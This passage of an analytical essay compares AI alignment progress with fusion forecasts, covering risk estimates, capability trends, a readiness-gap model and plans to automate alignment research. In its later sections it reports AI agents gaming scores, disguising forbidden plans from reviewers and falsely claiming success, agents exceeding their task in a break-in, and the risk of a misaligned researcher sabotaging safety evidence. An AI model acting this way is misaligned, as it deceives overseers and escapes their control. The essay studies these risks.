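Garriga-Alonso answers the objection that models are still too weak to attempt a takeover by saying that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen any. The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after he wrote, partly fits his argument, because the agents misbehaved seriously but at least one wrote that it was going beyond its task. But his argument depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in what they write, and OpenAI now reports that it can rely less and less on what its models write.

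Hubinger has changed his mind too, but by less. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three problems would prove catastrophic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he returned to them almost two years later:

| Possible source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, the first stage of training, produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
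| Later training brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | No new figure, and only easily detected cases so far |
| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards a model for gathering power and resources | 20–25% | No new figure, and hardly tested yet |

Hubinger lowered only the smallest of his three estimates. He doesn't combine them himself, but if the problems are independent and the other two estimates haven't changed, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic falls from about 37% to 34%, using the middle of each range. Developers had dealt mainly with the second problem, in forms that were easy to detect, and had barely encountered the third, which worried him most. The long-running model that OpenAI had to pause in 2026 is closer to the third kind, although its misconduct doesn't show that it was seeking power for its own sake.

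Others have become more optimistic about the methods but don't think the danger has passed. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic techniques for using AI to help oversee AI have worked better than he expected, but that researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped. He thinks a major international effort could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Dalrymple's estimate is similar but assumes no further progress, so their views differ far more than their figures do.

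Working researchers show little agreement on whether all this should change where the effort goes. In a survey at one summit for people who work on existential risks, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. Almost all of that lean came from respondents who expect AGI relatively late.

### Estimates of how much work remains

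Olah's scale offers another way to think about the date, since a harder problem should take longer. Its marks run from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Someone who is uncertain can spread their probability across several marks, and Hubinger puts a substantial share on the harder ones.

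Early in 2026 an alignment researcher tried to find alignment's place on the scale by counting years of work. He used AI models to make rough estimates:

| Problem | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far |
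| AI safety and alignment, still unsolved | 3,600–27,000 so far |

He guessed that alignment was 10–20% done, judging by what the field had achieved for its effort. If that effort was about 10,000 person-years, the middle estimate, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. That would be a few times as much work as steam-engine safety took and a small fraction of what the Moon landings took.

If the total work done doubles every three years, a rate chosen only for illustration, the field would go from 20% to 100% in about seven years and from 10% to 100% in about ten. The researcher thought that at the current pace the field probably would not finish before superintelligence arrived, which he assumed was 5 to 20 years away.

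The inputs are very uncertain. When he had AI models estimate the work done so far, one estimate was 5,300–8,700 person-years and another was 12,000–26,000. A reader objected that a year of research today achieves more than one in the nineteenth century. The researcher replied that his guess already reflected modern productivity because he had based it mainly on progress in the past five years.

Nobody can know what share of the work is done without knowing how much there is. The table shows that the effort spent so far is a poor guide to how much work a problem needs. Mathematicians have spent less time on P versus NP than engineers spent on steam-engine safety, yet the question has been open since 1971. It may need a new idea, and hiring more people might not produce one. If alignment is like that, researchers could call it "10% done" before anyone has started on the part that matters.

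The history of steam engines is a reason to take less comfort from the easy end of the scale, where even Hubinger expects developers to manage. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle lacked adequate brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall.

An engineer who had studied every earlier steam engine could easily have made the same mistake. Cugnot could repair the vehicle and add brakes. Later builders learned from boilers that exploded and killed people, and making steam engines reasonably safe took about two centuries. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence leaves no chance to try again, even a problem that is easy to solve by trial and error could be fatal.

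The risk from misalignment depends on more than how hard alignment is, because developers might also fail to do work that they know how to do. A company racing a rival could skip a few months of fairly easy alignment research to avoid coming second. One critic of the comforting view guesses, off the cuff, that the risk of extinction from misalignment would still be about 10% even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence.

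### Too few dates for a slip rate

We can't calculate a slip rate for alignment from this record, because that takes at least two dated forecasts of the same goal, preferably from the same people. OpenAI named 2027 once and never published a revised date, and the London group named 2037 only once. Leike's milestones for 2025 and 2026 appear to have slipped, but he hasn't said when he now expects to reach them, so we don't know by how much. The other forecasts are odds, which can change even when the expected date for solving alignment doesn't. They can fall because AI is arriving sooner, or rise because failure seems less dangerous.

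For alignment, the claim that insiders' dates turn out too early therefore rests on a single goal, which OpenAI will probably miss. OpenAI made the goal ambitious on purpose and never supplied the computing power it had promised. Forecasters outside the company had little confidence in the goal. Even the fusion record, with dozens of forecasts over several decades, was too noisy for a fitted straight line to show whether the wait was shrinking.

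Insiders' incentives may not bias forecasts in the same direction either. Fusion researchers had reason to promise early results because they needed continued government funding. Garriga-Alonso thinks that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, since their jobs and their sense of importance depend on it. That would make alignment researchers' dates too late. Companies that want to release powerful models have the opposite incentive, to say that alignment is on track. Both incentives could affect a forecast from Anthropic or OpenAI.

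A proper survey could settle more than the existing record does, but it would have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers' dates typically differ from the average by 10 years, and someone surveys one group in 2026 and a different group in 2030. With four people in each group, the estimated slip rate would have a standard error of about 1.8, which is too large to distinguish a goal that is on schedule (a slip rate of 0) from one that is always the same distance away (a slip rate of 1). With fifty in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.5, which is just about small enough to distinguish the two.

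A survey that asked the same people both times would need fewer respondents, but it would also have to follow those who left the field. Otherwise it would lose people like Garriga-Alonso, who quit because they think the problem is nearly solved, and the remaining answers would make the predicted dates appear to have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind.

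## Whether capability is pulling ahead of alignment

AI capability has risen fairly smoothly for a year or two at a time, but it has changed speed in ways few people predicted. The comparison with fusion, however, also assumes a smooth and predictable rise, so that alignment falls further behind every year that it progresses slowly. It is harder to establish whether alignment is falling behind, because nobody has a graph of readiness to compare with those of capability.

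### How steadily capability has risen

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen along a straight line by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models set a new record between then and June 2026, and none was much more than two points off the line, or about two months' progress.

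That line began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among earlier models, the record had risen by only 6 points a year. A forecast made in June 2024 using that rate would have put the record at about 142 in June 2026, but it was 162. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

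In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so Epoch can't give a precise growth rate.

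The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

METR's task time horizon has risen steeply too. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Epoch AI estimates that its growth also sped up by about 40% in October 2024, after the first reasoning models appeared.

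A further change may have begun in October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since that October as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, and it warns that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

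Up to June 2026, Epoch's trend line for the whole industry shows no such bend. One reason is that METR also saw models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a steady trend with a single step up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Another is that Anthropic was catching up. In Epoch's data, its best model was three points behind the record in September 2025 and held the record by the following June, so the company could speed up without changing the industry's trend.

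Even specialists didn't foresee this. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Capability progress accelerated both times, so anyone who relied on the existing trend had less time than they thought. Capability is less predictable than the comparison with fusion implies, but so far that has put alignment in a worse position.

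### What the trend lines leave out

In 2026, the best models began to exceed what METR's tests could reliably measure. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer. Once the best models could do most of these 31, the suite could no longer measure further improvement. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

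In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Errors in estimated task lengths affect the trend less than their size suggests. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting them might cut the strongest models' time horizons by about 30%, and couldn't rule out a cut of 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% cut sets the trend back by about two months and a 60% cut by about five.

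A bigger problem is that a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, so a smooth curve of task lengths can hide quite uneven progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that lengthening a task from 2 to 30 minutes of human time adds hardly any difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

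Ability also varies widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Even within METR's own suite, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

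An overall score is also a poor guide to when a dangerous ability will appear. Suppose an index is a simple average of 20 skills, each scored out of 100, and a new model's score for breaking into computers rises from 10 to 90. The index rises by only four points, as it might after an ordinary release. Epoch's index is more elaborate than an average, but it also reduces many skills to one number. Pachocki points out that AI needn't surpass people at everything to become very dangerous, only at enough things, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a system is.

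Developers can therefore cross a warning threshold without noticing. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgement nearly four months after that date. At 14 points a year, the Epoch record rises by about four points in that time.

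### A target that rises

Physics determines what a fusion reactor has to achieve. The requirements Lawson worked out in 1955 still hold, and they don't rise when an experiment goes well. If every fusion laboratory closed for ten years, the staff would come back to the same problem.

If alignment researchers aim to be ready for the newest system, their target moves with every release. A simple model illustrates how much this matters. Its numbers are invented, except for the rate of capability growth, which is roughly Epoch's trend. Suppose the newest systems gain 15 points of capability a year, while the highest capability level with adequate evidence of safety rises by 10 points a year. Suppose also that the distance between these two levels, the readiness gap, is 10 points today.

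After one year, the evidence covers today's newest systems, but the gap has grown to 15 points because developers have built more capable ones. After another year, the gap is 20 points. Developers eventually become ready for each model, but only after they have built more capable ones.

In general, let capability rise by c points a year and the evidence by a points a year, starting from a gap of G₀. After t years, the gap is

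G(t) = G₀ + (c − a)t

and the years remaining until the evidence covers the systems that are newest at that moment are

H(t) = G(t)/a

The slip rate, 1 + dH/dt, then works out as c/a, the speed of capability divided by the speed of alignment. Capability rises by 15 points a year in each of these cases:

| Rise in the evidence of safety | Wait until today's newest systems are ready | Gap after four years | Wait for the newest systems of that time | Slip rate |
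|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 1 year | 30 points | 3 years | 1.5 |
| 15 points a year | 8 months | 10 points | 8 months | 1 |
| 20 points a year | 6 months | None (it closes after two years) | None | 0.75 until the gap closes |

If alignment and capability advance at the same speed, alignment is always eight months from being ready for the newest system. This matches the joke that fusion power is always the same number of years away, even though the alignment work is going well. Developers could manage the delay by waiting eight months before using each model. If alignment advances more slowly than capability, the wait grows by half a year every year.

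For a fixed level of capability, the slip rate is 0 in all three cases. So one researcher could say alignment is on schedule and another could say it is receding, and both could be right about the same work.

Faster capability growth can also reverse the result. When the evidence rises by 20 points a year and capability by 15, the gap shrinks by 5 points a year. If capability growth then sped up 1.9 times, as METR estimates it did at Anthropic, capability would rise by 28.5 points a year, and the gap would grow by 8.5 points a year unless alignment sped up too.

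Nobody measures the second line, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. Evidence of safety has no agreed unit, and what counts as adequate depends on the use. The line may not be straight. It could jump after a discovery, flatten once people can no longer follow what models do, or even fall as developers lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Pachocki notes that AI systems now have to cope with a variety of other AI systems and that this environment is changing very quickly. Evidence about a model could therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

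Developers could publish the date when they finished training a model and the date when they judged the evidence of its alignment adequate for a stated use. If the time between the two dates kept growing, capability would probably be pulling ahead of alignment. A company in a hurry could shorten that time by accepting weaker evidence, so someone outside the company would have to judge the evidence too.

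### Evidence that the gap is widening

Pachocki, who sees both OpenAI's alignment work and its unreleased models, wrote in September 2026 that progress on alignment that carries over to new situations "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". The word "outstrip" implies that alignment has to progress faster than capability. In the model above, the gap stays the same if both progress at the same speed, and closes only if alignment progresses faster. He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

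He is well placed to know, and his statement goes against his company's interest in releasing better models quickly. But he gives no figures for how fast capability or alignment is advancing, and "may not" leaves open that alignment is advancing fast enough. "For much longer" suggests that he still thought it defensible to continue at full speed for a while.

OpenAI was not slowing its research at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, though he says this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

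Anthropic's leaders have expressed a similar concern. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR was then partway through its assessment, which found that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase. None of this measures how fast alignment is progressing. But to keep the gap at Anthropic from growing faster, the evidence of safety would have to speed up by the same number of points a year as capability has.

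Capability can also be expected to advance faster than alignment because success is easier to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has brought large gains in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers cannot easily check whether a model will behave well in a situation that nobody has tried, so they can train for capability more directly than for alignment that generalises.

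Far fewer people work on alignment, too. In early 2023, an estimated 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research, while plausibly 100,000 or more worked on machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 employees were on the team studying how to align systems that people can't reliably supervise. The field has grown since then.

Having 300 times as many people doesn't mean that capability advances 300 times as fast. Most of those 100,000 weren't building the most powerful models, and some work advances both capability and alignment. Training on human feedback, for example, was an advance in alignment that was also key to making the first AI assistants. But counting people leaves out computing power. Pachocki attributes most progress in capability to larger computers, and OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the share of computing power it was promised.

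More money is available if companies or governments choose to spend it. The Apollo programme cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, about 40% of OpenAI's valuation in early 2026.

The person who made the 2023 comparison saw the imbalance as grounds for hope. He argued that the effort spent on alignment up to then wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so slow progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable. If he is right, the gap comes at least partly from a lack of resources, as much of the delay in American fusion does, and a larger effort could narrow it. But we can't tell from the imbalance how much faster alignment research would progress with more people.

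### Evidence that alignment is keeping up

Newer models have generally done better on alignment tests than older ones, as in Anthropic's audits. These results are evidence against the idea that greater capability inevitably makes models behave worse. They also suggest that developers can fix many of the faults they find, at least while people can still follow what the models do.

But a model can behave better than its predecessor in every row of the table above while the gap between capability and alignment widens. The tests measure how often a model misbehaves, whereas the gap depends on how capable a system can be before the evidence of its safety becomes inadequate. That evidence has to be stronger when a failure would do more harm. Suppose each new model misbehaves half as often as the last but does three times as much damage when it does. Every audit would show an improvement, but the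 expected damage would rise by 50% with each release.

Capability may also be growing more slowly in practice than the graphs suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI for real research. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of task that the AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's graph had predicted. OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune, give this some support. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which its agents succeeded, a person had to step in at least once.

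If Naam is right, the first line in the model rises by less than 15 points a year for everyday work, and alignment has less to catch up with. But four months at one company is a short record, and slow progress at messy office work is only limited reassurance about dangerous skills. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and reinforcement learning quickly improves models at tasks with such clear results. Pachocki says models are already becoming superhuman at it. They could become dangerous in this way long before they have the judgement that open-ended research requires.

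## Whether more capable AI will speed up alignment research

A more capable AI system might help researchers align the next one. Fusion research has no equivalent, since even a hotter plasma can't help physicists build a reactor. If AI does help, the same rise in capability that widens the readiness gap could also provide the labour to close it, and fusion would be a poor guide to how alignment research will progress.

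AI already does part of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that over 2025 Claude took over almost all research coding, most routine experiments and most transcript reading. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of alignment work said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they judged correctly, the tools raised the output of each remaining person by at least 11–33%, which is useful but far less than Leike's plan needs.

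### Leike's plan

The plan has four steps:

1. Developers build a model that is as good as people at alignment research.
2. People check its work and look for signs of deception until they have grounds to trust it.
3. The model works out how to align a somewhat more capable successor.
4. Each successor does the same for the next, until one of them can align superintelligence.

The second step depends on research being easier to check than to produce. Leike told AXRP that recognising a good alignment paper is much easier than writing one, though still not easy. A human-level system would also be working in his team's field, so the team should be able to follow what it does.

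He expects AI to take over the work task by task. If it takes over a share a of the work and does that part almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

Automating 90% of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. But if 5% of the work is judgement that only people can supply, research can become at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. Leike says that judgement about what to try currently takes very little of his team's time.

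AI could help with the checking too. Researchers can plant subtle flaws in pieces of work, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed versions from the originals, and ask another copy to write critiques. Suppose the first copy detects 90% of the flaws, but the critiques mention only 50%. The model then has information about many flaws that it doesn't report, so people can't rely on its critiques. A smaller difference between the two rates would be more reassuring.

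AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that this training might produce critiques that merely sound right to people. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions to answer. He proposed deliberately training some models to deceive, to see whether the checks catch them.

### Research that comes with a score

Alignment research is easiest to automate when a program can grade the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues automated research on one such problem, training a strong model using only a weak model's labels. They scored methods by the performance gap recovered, where 1 is full success. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Then nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, with 800 hours of combined work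 at a cost of about $18,000.

That figure probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code. Another leading method brought no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic also says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation.

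The agents also cheated. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. But the researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports Leike's premise, at least for ideas that people can still follow.

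A later study at Anthropic dealt with actual misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and giving in to tricks that elicit harmful answers. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. On each test, the score was

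share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one or more of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

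The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and automated audits mostly confirmed the improvement.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also makes the agents' result look better than it is.

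Another of their experiments came closer to Leike's third step. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the two models are only two points apart on Epoch's index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

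### Research without a score

Open-ended research requires deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using questions from two papers that were not yet public so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

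The agents did essentially all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and a reviewer set up to act like a conference referee never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and couldn't use the criticism to improve the research. Checking research may well have been easier than producing it, but this is uncertain because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

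Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had set the September 2026 deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so OpenAI reported reaching the goal on time. Its next target, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

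These results are compatible because an intern works on tasks that someone else has defined, and the agents in the case studies did poorly when they had to make more of the decisions themselves. Leike's plan can use interns immediately, but its later steps need a system that can also judge what direction the research should take.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

Much alignment research has no test that could be used to score it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) how automated research could mislead people even if the AI has no hidden plans. The research is meant to estimate how likely the next model is to be safe. Someone has to decide, for example, what an honesty test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. They argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so human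 approval doesn't show that an answer is right.

Training an AI to do research that reviewers approve of can make its remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose each of its reports contains ten mistakes, and reviewers catch nine. If training removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch, each report will contain only the one they miss, so every report will look flawless. In most sciences, a later experiment would expose that mistake, but in alignment, people might discover it only after releasing a misaligned system.

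Current models already misrepresent their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Those failures were easy to detect because the testers knew no honest solution existed.

Leike says developers can write detailed marking schemes and improve them whenever an agent finds a way around them. They can also let agents try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Anthropic suggests that the number of attempts may make up for poor judgement, and that better ways of learning from a weak supervisor could help train AI to judge work that has no clear score. Replication guards against lucky results, but it doesn't reveal that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

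Another difficulty is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's essay argued that human science can be trusted because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it then passes three safety studies. A safe model always passes, while an unsafe one passes one time in five. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe drops to just under 1%. If the studies all make the same errors, they provide no more evidence than a single study, and the chance is 17%.

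There is some evidence that AI systems doing research tend to produce similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' false beliefs used the same basic approach. Wen and colleagues' agents also converged on a few ideas unless each was given a different starting point, which helped a lot. Developers could also seek more varied ideas by using models from several companies, but those models may share weaknesses too, as the repeated failures of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

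Human researchers can also share a mistaken belief. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They had time to discover their error through experiments, and eventually did.

### Trusting the first researcher

If the first automated researcher is secretly misaligned, it could sabotage the evidence about its successors, and each of them could do the same. People therefore have to establish that it is trustworthy without relying on its research. Filan asked Leike whether this makes the plan circular. A system that can solve alignment has to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, which might already make it dangerous. If developers can align that system, they may have already solved the problem they wanted it to solve.

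Leike replied that quite a lot would be left. A superintelligence would act in every field, on a much larger scale, and people would want far more certainty about it. The first automated researcher could work on small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing long-term goals. Developers could measure its dangerous skills, such as copying itself to an outside computer, separately from its skill at research. Because it wouldn't have to compete with commercial products, they could accept restrictions that made it less capable.

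Restricting the first AI researcher to small, self-contained tasks makes it easier to align than a superintelligence, but also limits what it can contribute. Such tasks suit engineering, which agents already do well. It is less clear that completing many of them requires or produces good judgement about a whole research programme.

Leike would also keep some checks out of training, because a model trained to pass a test may learn only to pass it. He wants independent evidence, for example from looking for deception in the model's internal activity.

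In the August study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to examine the code and reasoning behind 1,601 methods from today's agents, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of these methods became a reported result. But some agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from the reviewer, and the researchers warn that a system that pursues high scores more aggressively could manipulate the tests.

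### Two feedback loops

Even trustworthy automated researchers might not narrow the gap, because they can work on capability too. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, people use trustworthy AI to make further AI development safer, which lets them use more capable AI for the same purpose. He wants people to use the safety loop to "either outpace or restrain" the capability loop. If AI labour can't help safety work about as much as it helps capability work, he expects disaster unless the problem turns out to be fairly easy or people restrain capability development.

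Carlsmith calls the best time to use AI for alignment research a "sweet spot", when AI can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower people. How long this period lasts depends on the order in which AI gains skills. If AI learns to automate capability research before alignment research, capabilities will start to accelerate first.

Soares argues that people can't properly aim an AI system without understanding how it works, and that the same understanding would let them find and fix inefficiencies, making the system more capable. He thinks the capability gains probably come first, so alignment is always catching up. Pachocki also calls progress on alignment and monitoring "very intertwined" with general AI progress. But he wants to direct increasingly automated research towards alignment and slow down where necessary, whereas Soares would rather stop and look for a way to avoid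 the problem altogether.

Chen and colleagues' agents are a partial counterexample, because they reduced misbehaviour while leaving measured capabilities largely unchanged. Soares would probably not be persuaded, since he regards training away visible bad behaviour as superficial, and his argument concerns the deeper understanding he thinks superintelligence will require.

Leike thinks that automation favours alignment because the field is smaller. In 2023, an estimated 300 people worked on technical safety and 100,000 on machine learning. If each field gained 10,000 automated researchers, the safety workforce would become 34 times as large, while the machine learning workforce would grow by a tenth. But if every person got the same number of AI assistants instead, both workforces would grow by the same factor. Companies decide which of these happens when they allocate computing power.

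The earlier model of the readiness gap shows how much the balance matters. In it, capability rises by 15 points a year and the evidence of safety by 10. The speed-ups below are invented, and the slip rate is for being ready for the newest systems:

| Effect of automation | Capability, points a year | Evidence of safety, points a year | Change in the gap | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | Grows by 5 points a year | 1.5 |
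| Doubles both speeds | 30 | 20 | Grows by 10 points a year | 1.5 |
| Triples alignment, speeds up capability by half | 22.5 | 30 | Shrinks by 7.5 points a year | 0.75 |
| Triples capability, speeds up alignment by half | 45 | 15 | Grows by 30 points a year | 3 |

If automation favours alignment, a gap of 10 points closes in 16 months. Until then, the date for being ready for the newest systems still slips by nine months a year, half as fast as before, and it stops slipping once the gap closes. A long record of delay under human research would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what comes next. If automation favours capability, the gap reaches 40 points after one year, instead of 15. If automation speeds up both equally, a gap that was already growing grows twice as fast.

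Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole. The managers' poll suggests a gain of at least 11–33% in late 2025, and METR estimates that capability at Anthropic has since risen 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures can't show which kind of research is benefiting more, because the poll gives only a minimum and measured what the tools were worth to managers, while METR measured the models themselves.

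Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to get. Their agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each attempt took half an hour to train. But the most serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each method took three days to test, five agents would need about three months to try 150. Large training runs also slow capability research. Leike points out that they take months, during which alignment researchers can use the best existing model.

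Carlsmith concludes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people should try extremely hard to automate the work, despite the many ways it could fail. Making superintelligence safe might take an enormous amount of research, and there might not be much time to do it.

### When alignment needs help from stronger AI

Pachocki doesn't expect a theory of how models generalise soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right and readiness requires such a theory, developers have to make some of the progress in capability before they are ready for the rest. A forecast of readiness then depends on a forecast of capability. If AI systems that can do useful research arrive two years late, readiness may also be two years late, even if the alignment team has done everything it planned.

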